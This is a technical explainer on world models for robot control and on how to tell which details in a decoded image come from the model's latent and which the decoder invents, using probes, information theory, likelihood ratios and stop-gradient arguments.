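# Separating what a world model's latent contains from what the image decoder adds

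## How a world model's prediction becomes a picture

A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions that a robot or game-playing program takes. Many world models compress each camera image into a latent, a vector or grid of numbers that represents the scene at one moment. They then use the current latent to predict the next latent rather than the next image. A separate network, the decoder, can turn a latent back into an image, and researchers often judge a world model by looking at these decoded images.

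World models predict latents mainly because this takes less computation than predicting images. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained four physical robots with a latent world model. They say that predicting latents instead of images makes errors accumulate less and allows training on very large batches. It also reduces the computation needed for planning. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) built a planner called PlaNet that compares thousands of action sequences at every time step without generating an image for any of them.

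### One frame, from camera to picture

Push-T is a common test task in which a simulated robot pusher, drawn as a blue dot, shoves a T-shaped block across a flat surface to a target position. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 20,000 recorded episodes of Push-T. The model has 15 million parameters, which makes it small enough to follow from end to end.

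A frame arrives as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. The encoder cuts it into patches, relates the patches to one another and returns 192 numbers:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the frame at time $t$ and $z_t$ is an encoded latent, meaning one that the encoder computed from a real observation. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of the latent's 192 numbers, so none is reserved for the block's angle. If the latent contains the angle at all, the angle is probably represented as a pattern across many of the numbers.

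The second network supplies the dynamics. Maes and colleagues call it the predictor. It takes the latents of up to three recent frames together with the pusher's next actions, and it outputs 192 numbers for a frame that it has not seen:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

The hat marks a predicted latent. To predict further ahead, the model feeds $\hat z_{t+1}$ back into the predictor with the next actions, obtains $\hat z_{t+2}$, and so on. This chain of predictions is called a rollout, or "imagination" in many papers. Each step covers five of the pusher's elementary actions, so a five-step rollout reaches 25 time steps ahead. If the rollout starts from three real frames, the fourth prediction is the first based entirely on earlier predictions, and any error in those carries over into it.

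The planner works without decoding any predicted latents into pictures. It encodes a picture of the goal, then searches for actions that make the squared distance between the last predicted latent and the goal's latent small. On Push-T, it tries 300 action sequences per round for up to 30 rounds, so a single plan can involve up to 45,000 predicted latents.

A world model's latent becomes a picture only if someone adds a decoder. Maes and colleagues use a decoder with 196 learned query vectors, one for each 16 × 16 patch of the output image. Each query retrieves information from the latent, and the network then produces the pixels of that patch. The queries and the decoder's other weights stay the same from frame to frame, so only the latent's 192 numbers change the picture. The weights can therefore store anything that doesn't vary, such as the colour of the pusher or the shape of the block.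 This is harmless for details that really are constant, but it becomes a problem for details that vary, because the decoder has to fill every pixel even when the latent doesn't determine what belongs there.

A probe is a small model trained to read one named quantity from the latent, and it outputs a number instead of a scene. With a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the latent's 192 numbers, Maes and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.986 with the block's true location and 0.902 with its angle. Using a small neural network as the probe raised these correlations to 0.999 and 0.990. Both quantities can therefore be recovered from encoded latents on Push-T, though the angle is harder to recover.

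Latents vary widely in size. The robot-arm model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) represents each 256 × 256 frame as a 16 × 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each. That makes 360,448 numbers, more than the frame itself contains. A decoder for such a grid has far more input than a decoder for 192 numbers, but the size of a latent doesn't show which details of the scene it contains.

### Latents that learn from images

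World models differ in what shapes the latent during training. In the Dreamer family, image reconstruction is a major influence. Most Dreamer models use a recurrent state-space model, which Hafner and colleagues introduced with PlaNet. It splits the state into two parts. The deterministic part, $h$, is calculated from the past without randomness and serves as memory. The stochastic part, $z$, is drawn at random from a distribution that the network computes.

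PlaNet combines a deterministic part, $h$, with a random part, $z$, because each has a weakness on its own. A purely deterministic model predicts only one future even where several are possible, and a planner can easily exploit its mistakes. A purely random model has trouble carrying information across many steps, since the information must pass through a new random draw at each step. In the block-pushing case, $h$ could retain where the block was before the robot's arm covered it, while $z$ could express that the block may either slide or tip.

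DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, computes the following at each step, with $x_t$ as the camera image:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{memory:}\quad & h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{with the image:}\quad & z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\\
\text{without the image:}\quad & \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)\\
\text{decoder:}\quad & \hat x_t \sim p(\hat x_t \mid h_t, z_t)
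\end{aligned}
$$

Here, the latent is the pair of $h$ and $z$. An encoded latent contains a $z$ drawn using the current image, while a predicted latent contains a $\hat z$ drawn from memory alone. The decoder takes both parts of the latent as input, so even a picture decoded from an encoded latent can include things that appeared only in earlier frames.

During training, the decoder learns to reconstruct $x_t$, and its error flows back through the latent into the encoder and the memory. This trains the latent to hold the information used for reconstruction. Two further loss terms pull the encoded and predicted distributions of $z$ towards each other, which favours information the model can predict. The latent is therefore a compromise between reconstructing the scene and predicting it. Wu and colleagues say the decoder provides a rich learning signal and lets people inspect the predictions,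 but the robot does not need it while learning behaviour from rollouts.

The decoder's equation describes a distribution over images, but PlaNet's decoder outputs only the mean, so it is deterministic and returns one image per latent. Training it amounts to minimising squared pixel error. If the latent doesn't specify the block's angle, the image that minimises this error is an average over the possible angles, which usually looks like a smear. A stochastic decoder also takes in random numbers, so it can return many images for one latent. The usual example is a diffusion decoder, which starts from noise and removes it in steps, guided by the latent. When the angle is unspecified, a good stochastic decoder can draw a sharp block at one angle on one run and at a different angle on the next.

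Dreamer 4 moved away from the recurrent design. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train an encoder and decoder together to reconstruct video frames, hiding a random share of the image patches from the encoder. They then freeze this pair and train a separate dynamics network to predict its latents. The dynamics network starts each new latent as random noise and refines it in four passes, so the latent depends partly on chance before the decoder receives it. The decoder can use the latents of earlier frames as well as the current one. The resulting agent, which learned only from recorded play, obtained diamonds in the video game Minecraft in 0.7% of hour-long episodes. It practised on sequences of latents, and Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap decoded some of them only so that readers could see them.

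### Latents that need no picture

Joint-embedding predictive models drop reconstruction from the training of the world model. They compare the predicted latent with the encoded latent of the frame that actually followed. In LeWorldModel the whole objective has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

With the first term alone, the encoder could give every frame the same latent, which would make prediction trivially perfect but useless. This is called collapse. The second term prevents it by pushing the latents $Z$ of a training batch towards a bell-shaped distribution, measured along 1,024 random directions. Other models avoid collapse by using an already trained encoder and keeping it frozen. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) does this, as does *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), with predictors of up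 to eight billion parameters for twelve kinds of robot.

Neither term of the LeWorldModel objective requires reconstructing pixels, so the latent can lose any visual detail that does not help prediction. This may be an advantage for control. When Maes and colleagues added a reconstruction loss, success on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. They suspect that the loss made the latent encode visual detail irrelevant to the task. The evidence is modest (50 test trajectories, with a spread of about 7.5 points for the weaker variant), but it agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found when they backpropagated the decoder's error into their predictor.

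The two families differ in their training objective but can share the same architecture. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) keeps Dreamer's recurrent state-space model and replaces its image reconstruction with prediction of the next frame's encoding. This version outperformed DreamerV3 on four navigation tasks that require memory.

A model trained in this way cannot produce images. To visualize its latents, researchers freeze the model and train a separate decoder, called a post-hoc decoder, on pairs of latents and real frames. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) gives this reason for adding one. The decoder usually learns from encoded latents, since these come with a true image to copy, and researchers then apply it to predicted latents as well. The decoder's input also matters, because a decoder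 attached to an earlier layer of the encoder could show details that never reach the predictor. In *LePlanner* (2026), a paper on a learned controller for latent world models, the decoder takes the same vector that the predictor rolls forward.

### Why people look, and what a picture leaves open

The most obvious reason to decode is debugging. The controller in *LePlanner* minimises a distance between vectors of 192 numbers, which no one can inspect by eye, so the paper decodes the planned states and compares them with what really happened. It also tests how far the pictures can be trusted. On a simple navigation task, the decoder reproduces unseen frames almost perfectly. On Push-T, its error is only 3.7 times lower than that of always guessing the average training image. According to *LePlanner*, this is good enough to locate the block and the pusher, but not good enough for blur to count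 as evidence about the world model.

Decoded images also help to locate the cause of a failure. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) stresses that the encoder, the dynamics and the decoder can each fail on their own, and that an early error passes through every later stage. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of hierarchical planning with LeWorldModel, shows the true future frame next to two reconstructions, one from its encoded latent and one from the predicted latent. If both are recognisable, a complete loss of visual information is a less likely cause of bad control.

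Some papers use decoded pictures to support claims about what a model "imagines" or has understood. Maes and colleagues decode rollouts of a robot arm moving a cube and conclude that the latents capture the overall scene but not fine details such as the angle of the gripper. Bredis and colleagues decode frozen latents and report that their model retains task-relevant objects over time, whereas in two rival models the objects appear briefly and fade. Zholus and colleagues show decoded rollouts from predictors of three sizes, and the larger ones preserve objects and contacts better. All three predictors share one encoder and one decoder, so apart from any randomness in the decoder, the differences must come from the predicted latents. This reasoning is sound for differences between the three predictors, but it does not show whether the latent specified any particular object in any one picture.

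Suppose a five-step Push-T rollout decodes to an image of a crisp block with its stem pointing left. The latent may have encoded that angle, in which case a latent encoding a different angle would have produced a different image. Or the latent may not have encoded the angle, and the decoder drew the stem pointing left because it did in most training frames. If the decoder also receives other inputs, such as the latents of earlier frames, it may have copied the block from the last frame the camera captured. If the decoder is stochastic, the angle may have come from random noise, and a second run could produce a different one.

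*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports a block in the wrong place in its decoded rollouts and names the decoder as the suspected source. Sharpness and realism can't distinguish between these possibilities, because a capable decoder draws sharp edges in every case and has learned to produce realistic images. Finding out where the block's angle came from requires changing something, such as the latent, the noise or the decoder's training, and checking whether the angle changes too.

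## What it means for a detail to come from the latent

Every decoded picture combines information from the latent for that frame with what the decoder has learned about how frames look in general. Most details depend on both, so a definition of "came from the latent" must cover mixed cases. A small invented world helps, because a reader can work out every probability in it by hand.

### A world with four details

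Each frame of this invented world shows a table on which four details vary:

- A block stands on the left or on the right, each in half of the frames.
- The block's shadow falls on the side opposite the block in 98% of frames and on the same side in the other 2%.
- A lamp is lit in 95% of frames, regardless of everything else.
- The floor is grey in half of the frames and brown in the other half, again regardless of everything else.

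The latent $z$ stores only the block's side. The decoder was trained on so many frames that it has learned all of these frequencies exactly.

### What an ideal decoder draws

Bayes' rule gives the distribution over images from which an ideal stochastic decoder would sample:

$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(z)}$$

Here $p(x)$, the decoder prior, is how often the image $x$ occurs in the training data. The term $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that the encoder turns $x$ into $z$, and $p(z)$ only scales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. With a deterministic encoder, $p(z \mid x)$ is 1 for images that encode to $z$ and 0 for all others. The ideal decoder then samples from the images that encode to $z$ in proportion to $p(x)$, so common images come up more often than rare ones.

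Suppose the latent is "left". Eight scenes have the block on the left, but two of them make up 93% of the draws. Both have the shadow on the right and the lamp lit, and they differ only in the colour of the floor. Every draw is sharp throughout, so you can't tell from the image itself that the latent fixed the block's position and the decoder sampled the floor's colour at random.

A decoder trained to minimise squared pixel error, like PlaNet's, averages over the possible images instead. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained networks to turn image features back into images, and they write this average as a conditional mean:

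$$\hat x(z) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$$

Each image is weighted in the average by its probability given the features. Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the amount of blur in the average as a measure of what the features do not determine.

Blur shows that the latent doesn't specify a detail only if the alternatives are about equally common. In the four-detail example, the floor comes out halfway between grey and brown, a visible sign that the latent doesn't specify which it is. But the lamp comes out at 95% of its full brightness, which looks almost exactly like a lit lamp, although the latent contains nothing about the lamp either.

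Blur can also appear when the latent specifies the detail, because a weak decoder, such as the Push-T decoder in *LePlanner*, may fail to draw it. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* reports that the T-shaped block's rotation is blurred both in frames decoded from real observations and in predicted frames. Since the blur is present before any prediction, the predictor can't be its only cause. The angle may be missing from the encoded latent, or the decoder may be unable to render it.

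Sharpness depends largely on how the decoder is designed. Hussein, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Constructive Approaches to Perception-Aware Lossy Source Coding* with a point on a circle of radius 1 and a one-bit code that records whether the point is on the left or right half. The decoder with the smallest mean squared error returns the average position of that half, which is 0.64 from the centre and so inside the circle. If the circle represents the set of natural images, this average is not a natural image. A second decoder receives the same bit but draws a random point from the correct half. Its output always lies on the circle and so looks natural, but its mean squared error is exactly twice as large, about 1.19 instead of 0.595.

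The same rule applies to the floor's colour. If grey is 0 and brown is 1, the muddy average has a squared error of 0.25, while a sharp colour chosen at random has an expected squared error of 0.5. *Universal Rate-Distortion-Perception Representations for Lossy Compression* (2021) studies encodings that stay fixed while different decoders trade accuracy against realism. For Gaussian data, the penalty for keeping the encoding fixed can be small. A researcher can therefore make decoded rollouts look much more realistic without changing the world model.

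### How much of a detail depends on the latent

The law of total variance turns attribution into a number. Let $x$ now stand for a single detail, written as a number, such as 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for an unlit one:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid z)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z])$$

The first term on the right measures how much the detail varies among frames with the same latent. The second measures how much the detail's average varies as the latent changes. Dividing the second term by the total gives the share of the detail's variation that depends on the latent, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

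For the shadow, let 1 mean right and 0 mean left. The shadow is on each side in half of the frames, so its variance is 0.25. Its average is 0.98 when the block is on the left and 0.02 when the block is on the right. Both averages are 0.48 from the overall average of 0.5, so the second term is $0.48^2 = 0.2304$, and the share is $0.2304 / 0.25 \approx 0.92$. The remaining variance, $0.98 \times 0.02 = 0.0196$, comes from the unusual frames.

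| Detail | What the squared-error decoder draws when $z$ is "left" | How often a sampled detail matches the true frame | Share that depends on the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Sharp block on the left | 100% | 1 |
| Shadow | Shadow at 98% strength on the right, 2% on the left | 96% | 0.92 |
| Lamp | Lamp at 95% brightness | 90.5% | 0 |
| Floor | Colour halfway between grey and brown | 50% | 0 |

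The lamp is the detail most likely to mislead, because a stochastic decoder draws it correctly in about nine frames out of ten ($0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$) even though none of its variation depends on the latent. Frequent agreement with the real frame therefore doesn't prove that the latent specified a detail.

Nobody knows $\mathbb{E}[x \mid z]$ exactly for a real model, so researchers estimate it with a probe. *H-JEPA* (2026), a paper on hierarchical world models, fits small neural networks to frozen latents and reports their squared error divided by the variance of the probed quantity. This ratio is a practical estimate of the first term's share. An imperfect probe makes larger errors than necessary, so, apart from sampling error, the ratio is an upper limit on the share of the variance that the latent leaves unexplained. Maes and colleagues obtained a correlation of 0.990 for the angle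 of the Push-T block. By the same reasoning, its square, about 0.98, is a lower limit on the share of the angle's variance that LeWorldModel's encoded latent explains.

The share depends on the data set as well as the latent. If the shadow falls on either side at random in a new set of frames, its share drops from 0.92 to 0, although neither the latent nor the decoder has changed. If the lamp is lit in every frame, its variance is zero and its share is undefined.

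The share also measures only averages. A latent might record whether a block is spinning but not which way it points, which would change the spread of possible angles but not their average. This can't happen for details with two possible values, such as those in the example. The share also summarises many frames, so it can't be used to judge a single picture. In the 2% of frames where the shadow is on the block's own side, the ideal decoder still draws it on the opposite side 98% of the time.

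### Whether the shadow is in the latent

Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Before anyone looks at the latent, the side of the shadow $S$ is a coin toss, which is one bit of uncertainty. Once the latent is known, 0.14 bits remain:

$$I(z; S) = H(S) - H(S \mid z) \approx 1 - 0.14 = 0.86 \text{ bits}$$

Yet the latent contains nothing about the shadow beyond what the side of the block, $B$, already implies:

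$$I(z; S \mid B) = 0$$

These two results support opposite answers to the question of whether the shadow is "in" the latent.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation" in *Use and usability*. In the loosest sense they describe, an internal state represents anything it reliably carries information about, just as a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. In this sense, the latent represents the shadow as well as the block.

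*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) gives a similar answer. It defines what a state represents as whatever a chosen readout recovers from it, regardless of what caused the state. A readout that returns "shadow right" whenever the block is on the left is correct in 98% of frames. In the other 2%, by this definition, the latent misrepresents the shadow. The paper rules out readouts that return the same answer for every input, so one that always returns "lamp lit" doesn't qualify, even though it is correct in 95% of frames.

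On the second answer, the shadow is not in the latent. Nothing in $z$ marks the frames with an unusual shadow, and no edit to $z$ could move the shadow without also moving the block. The rule that connects the two is in the decoder's weights. The relationship is also asymmetric, because the latent still adds 0.14 bits about the block once the side of the shadow is known.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh et al., 2021) shows how to measure this kind of additional information. The method trains one probe on a baseline variable and another on the baseline together with the representation, then subtracts the first probe's performance from the second's. The experiments test language models, using the word itself as the baseline and properties such as its part of speech as the target. In an ordinary comparison, part-of-speech information in ELMo appeared to fall from 0.20 bits in one layer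 to 0.16 in the next. After conditioning on the word, the fall was only from 0.22 to 0.20, so much of the apparent loss was information that the word already supplied.

A probe for the shadow that receives only the side of the block reaches 0.86 bits, and adding $z$ does not raise this. If the latent recorded the shadow separately, adding $z$ would bring the probe to a full bit. Detecting this difference of only 0.14 bits depends on the unusual frames. A test set of 1,000 frames would contain about 20 of them, so an experimenter would do better to stage more.

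A test of plain information can also miss something that a conditional test finds. For example, a latent might record only whether the shadow is on its usual side. That alone gives no information about whether the shadow is on the left or the right, but together with the side of the block it determines the answer.

A detail is *stored* if the latent contains information about it beyond what other named details imply. It is *implied* if the latent contains information about it only through another detail. It is *invented* if the latent contains no information about it and the decoder fills it in from its prior. In the example, the block is stored, the shadow is implied, and the lamp and floor are invented. An invented detail can still be correct, as the lamp usually is.

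Dosovitskiy and Brox give a real example of implied and invented detail. They trained a network to reconstruct colour photographs from image features computed from greyscale versions. The features contained no colour, but the network often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly because the shapes and textures in the features imply those colours. It left some people grey, which is what averaging over many possible clothing colours would produce, and it occasionally chose a wrong colour.

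Dosovitskiy and Brox found a similar effect with brightness. One type of feature, which summarises the directions of edges, should contain no information about absolute brightness, yet the reconstructions had dark regions in the right places. To check whether the features still contained some of this information, they multiplied the input image by 10 and by 0.1, and the reconstruction hardly changed. They concluded that the network was inferring brightness from the pattern of edges and the content of the scene.

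Whether the latent must store a shadow or only imply it depends on the claim. An implied shadow is enough to show that a rollout puts shadows in the right place under ordinary lighting. The shadow has to be stored if the claim is that the model keeps track of shadows, and so would register the effect of a second light.

### Present, correctly predicted, and used

A detail can be present in a predicted latent and still be wrong. Suppose the block ends up on the left but the dynamics network predicts "right". The decoder then draws a crisp block on the right, with its shadow on the left. Because the picture matches the latent, no improvement to the decoder would correct the error. *MEND* (2026) calls this kind of error, in which the predicted latent itself is wrong, "latent hallucination". In latents made of many vectors, it finds that a small subset of the vectors accounts for a disproportionate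 share of the error.

Mutual information alone wouldn't reveal such an error. A dynamics network that swapped left and right in every prediction would produce latents with a full bit of information about the block, yet every decoded block would be on the wrong side. Baker and colleagues make the same point with glasses that flip a person's view. The visual system carries as much information as before, but the person reaches in the wrong direction. To test whether a prediction is correct, researchers have to fit a probe on encoded latents and apply it unchanged to predicted ones, because a probe fitted on the swapped predictions would learn to swap them back.

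A detail can be present in the latent without anything using it. *The Objective Decides* (2026) describes a learned model of physical dynamics from which a probe could read a conserved quantity almost perfectly ($R^2$ near 1), although the model's own predictions did not depend on it. When the training objective rewarded conservation, the same quantity began to affect the predictions. The paper reports the same mismatch between what a probe can read and what the model uses in a pretrained physics model with 158 million parameters.

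Conversely, *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) notes that a world model can use a physical parameter that no linear probe can extract. The paper tests for use by comparing how strongly the model's forecasts depend on the parameter with how strongly the simulator's real outcomes do. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) similarly tests whether changing part of the model's internal state changes the rollout that follows.

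A detail in the latent can still be lost during planning. If the detail changes the latent's numbers only slightly, a sensitive probe can recover it, but it barely affects the distance to the goal's latent, which a planner like LeWorldModel's minimises. A good decoded picture is therefore weak evidence that a planner will succeed. *Mind the Gap* found that control failed even though predicted latents still decoded into images very similar to the real frames. The paper suggests the cause may be the high-level planning, the timing or the choice of subgoals.

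### Why decoding cannot add information

The data-processing inequality sets a limit on every decoder. Suppose the decoder receives nothing but the latent, so that the true scene $s$ affects the decoded image $\hat x$ only through $z$:

$$s \to z \to \hat x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(s; \hat x) \le I(s; z)$$

Such a decoder can't produce an image with more information about the scene than the latent has, however large or well trained the decoder is. In the four-detail example, the latent has zero bits about the floor, so the image does too. The drawn shadow, taken alone, has about 0.76 bits about the real one, less than the latent's 0.86, because a stochastic decoder adds random variation.

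In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) analyse the same chain for networks that restore damaged photographs. They define the inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem as the spread of possible originals that remains once the damaged photograph is known. No restoration method can reduce this uncertainty. They also prove that the errors of a perfectly realistic restoration have at least twice this uncertainty, a result similar to the doubled squared error on the circle.

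The decoder can use the knowledge of scenes in its fixed weights to convert "block left" into a shadow on the right, but those weights can't show that this particular frame is one of the unusual 2%.

Decoding can, however, make existing information easier to read. Hewitt and colleagues compare an encrypted document with its plain text. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. Similarly, a decoded picture may show a viewer something that a linear probe fails to extract.

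The inequality applies only if the latent is the decoder's only source of information about the frame. A decoder that also receives earlier frames can copy the floor from them. A decoder tested on its own training frames can reproduce a memorized floor, because small incidental differences between latents are enough to identify each frame. A correct floor in either case does not show that the world model represents floors. Attribution tests therefore need frames the decoder was not trained on and a complete list of its inputs.

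*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) extends the chain to the person who judges whether an image looks convincing. The judgement can't contain more information about the scene than the image does, unless the judge has another source. Improving the image after the latent is fixed may preserve information that a worse decoder would have lost, but it can't create new information about the scene.

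### How much a test result is worth

A test of attribution is useful to the extent that its result would have been different if the latent lacked the detail. Kamitani and Shirakawa measure this with the likelihood ratio. Let $T$ mean that the latent contains the detail and $C$ that the test came out positive:

$$\underbrace{\frac{\Pr(T \mid C)}{\Pr(\neg T \mid C)}}_{\text{odds after the test}} = \underbrace{\frac{\Pr(T)}{\Pr(\neg T)}}_{\text{odds before}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\Pr(C \mid T)}{\Pr(C \mid \neg T)}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

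A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Kamitani and Shirakawa stress the denominator, the probability of a positive result when the detail is absent. Good decoders raise this probability because they produce convincing images whatever the latent contains.

They illustrate this with assumed figures for images reconstructed from brain scans. If an image looks realistic 95% of the time when it reflects the target and 90% when it doesn't, a realistic image has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who was 50% confident that the image reflects the target would become about 51% confident. Another test is to use the image to pick out the true scene from 100 candidates. If an image that reflects the target succeeds 90% of the time and one that doesn't succeeds 1% of the time, a success has a likelihood ratio of 90, and the same person, again starting at 50%, would become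 about 99% confident.

A test of the floor colour needs candidates that are identical except for the floor. If the candidates in the four-detail example are random, an image with the block on the correct side already eliminates half of them, whatever colour it shows for the floor.

A match between a real detail and a decoded one is stronger evidence that the latent stores the detail when the detail is rare. Suppose the real lamp and the decoded lamp are both lit. This match would be certain if the latent stored the lamp perfectly, but it would happen 95% of the time anyway, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. If both are unlit, the ratio is 1/0.05, or 20. A shadow drawn correctly in its unusual position has a ratio of 50 in favour of a stored shadow over a merely implied one. A few well-chosen rare frames can therefore provide more evidence than a long gallery of typical ones,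 especially since the frames in a gallery often succeed for the same reasons, which reduces their combined weight.

People tend to overestimate the evidence in a detailed match because they imagine too many alternatives. The example allows 16 scenes, so a viewer who sees a decoded image match the real frame in all four details might put the chance of a coincidence at 1 in 16, or about 6%. The chance is actually higher, because the decoder draws common scenes far more often than rare ones. Even with an empty latent, a sampled image would match in every detail about 22% of the time, as if there were only 4.6 equally likely scenes. With the latent that stores only the block, all four details match 43% of the time. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the gap between imagined and actual evidence "phantom evidence". Higher resolution widens the gap, because it increases the number of images a viewer can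 imagine without adding to what the latent specifies.

A negative result also has a likelihood ratio. Under the assumed figures for realism, an unrealistic image has a ratio of 0.05/0.10, which halves the odds that it reflects the target. Failure to identify the scene among 100 candidates has a ratio of 0.10/0.99, which cuts the odds to about a tenth. A more demanding test can give more negative results even when the detail is present, for instance because the decoder is too weak to draw it, and each negative result is then less informative.

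The denominator also depends on how the decoder could have produced the detail if the latent didn't contain it. The decoder may have drawn the lamp from its prior, copied it from an earlier frame or reproduced it from its training data, and each explanation gives a different probability of a positive result. An unlit lamp in the decoded image has a ratio of 20 against the first explanation. But if the lamp was already unlit in an earlier frame that the decoder received, copying would have produced the same image, so the ratio against copying is close to 1.

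## Decoders that cannot influence the model

In joint training, as in DreamerV3, the decoder's error shapes the world model's latent, so a good picture doesn't show whether the model would have kept the same details without the decoder. One control is to train the decoder without changing the model, either by stopping the decoder's gradients from reaching the model or by freezing the model first.

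### How a stop-gradient works

Neural networks learn from gradients. The training program calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly larger, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. For an encoder with weights $\theta$ and a decoder with weights $\phi$, the image loss is:

$$z = \mathrm{enc}_\theta(x), \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{dec}_\phi(z), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat x - x \rVert^2$$

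The chain rule gives a gradient for each set of weights:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat x}\,\frac{\partial \hat x}{\partial \phi}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \hat x}\,\frac{\partial \hat x}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}$$

The encoder's gradient has to pass through the latent, so that is where researchers insert the stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}$. It passes the latent forward unchanged, but the training program treats its derivative as zero:

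$$\mathrm{sg}(z) = z, \qquad \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{sg}(z)}{\partial z} = 0$$

The decoder still receives the true latent and learns as before, but no gradient from the image loss reaches the encoder or anything else that helped compute the latent.

A model whose latent is a single number shows the difference between joint training and a stop-gradient. Let $f$ be a detail, such as the floor colour in the four-detail example, that equals $-1$ in half of the frames and $+1$ in the other half. The encoder stores it as $z = wf$ and the decoder draws $\hat f = dz$, so the squared error is $(dw - 1)^2$ for either colour. Suppose $w = 0$ and $d = 0.5$, so the latent holds nothing about the floor. Under joint training, the gradient for $w$ is $2(dw-1)d = -1$, and one step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises $w$ to 0.1. The latent now holds the floor colour, but only because the decoder's gradient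 reached the encoder. With a stop-gradient, $w$ stays at 0 and the decoder draws a colour halfway between the two, however long it trains.

If some other part of training has set $w$ to 0.1, a decoder behind a stop-gradient can raise $d$ to 10 and draw the floor at full strength. A vivid detail in the picture may therefore come from a faint trace in the latent. This trace would have little effect on a planner that compares latents, since changing the floor's colour adds only $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to the squared distance, compared with 4 if $w$ were 1.

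Freezing the model after training and then training a decoder on it gives the same protection. A decoder that trains behind a stop-gradient while the model is still learning has to follow a changing latent and may lag behind. On a frozen model, it can train until it stops improving, and researchers can compare several decoders trained on the same latents. Freezing also prevents less obvious ways for the decoder to affect the model. For example, if a single optimiser limits the total size of all gradients, a large decoder gradient shrinks the model's updates even when a stop-gradient keeps image gradients from reaching the model.

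In both cases, decoded images can still influence which model researchers report if the researchers use them to choose between versions.

Stop-gradients also have other uses in world models, so the term alone doesn't show that a decoder is detached. DreamerV3 uses them to balance the two loss terms that pull its encoded and predicted distributions together, while its decoder trains jointly with everything else. The question to ask of any model is which parts the image loss can change:

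| Arrangement | Can the image loss change the encoder? | Can it change the dynamics? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, as in DreamerV3 | Yes | Yes |
| Encoder and decoder trained first, then frozen, as in Dreamer 4 | Yes | Only indirectly, through the latents that the dynamics must predict |
| Frozen encoder, with image gradients reaching the predictor | No | Yes |
| Stop-gradient at the latent | No | No |
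| Decoder trained on a frozen model | No | No |

### What this rules out

When a decoded frame shows a detail correctly, the world model's own training or the image loss may have put it in the latent, or the decoder may have supplied it from its prior. Detaching the decoder rules out the image loss but not the other two explanations.

Training the decoder jointly with the model matters most for claims about what a model learns from a training objective. Results from a model trained this way are not evidence that predicting latents is enough to learn where objects are, because the model would also have learned this from the image loss. Joint training matters much less for a claim that the latent contains a given detail, because information that the image loss put into the latent is still information about the frame, and a planner can use it like any other.

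Detaching the decoder does not change its prior. A detached decoder trains on the same frames and learns the same base rates, so it still draws the lamp in the four-detail example as lit. The likelihood ratio for a correctly drawn lit lamp stays at about 1.05.

The decoder's prior may supply more of the image when the decoder is detached, because a model trained only to predict latents can discard visual details. So although pictures from a reconstruction-free model are better evidence about its training objective, their fine detail deserves more suspicion.

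### What happens when the image loss reaches the model

In DINO-WM, the decoder cannot influence the world model because its loss updates neither the encoder nor the predictor. The frozen encoder, the general-purpose vision network DINOv2, represents each frame as a 14 × 14 grid of 384-dimensional vectors. Zhou and colleagues train a predictor on these grids and, separately, a convolutional decoder that turns a grid back into pixels. The decoder trains only on latents of real frames.

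They then let the decoder's loss reach the predictor. Success on Push-T fell from 92% to 80%, and they describe the weaker version as falling slightly short. The main Push-T experiment used 50 tasks. If the ablation did too, the gap is six tasks, which could be chance. The standard model scored 92% here but 90% in the main results, so a difference of about one task between evaluations is to be expected.

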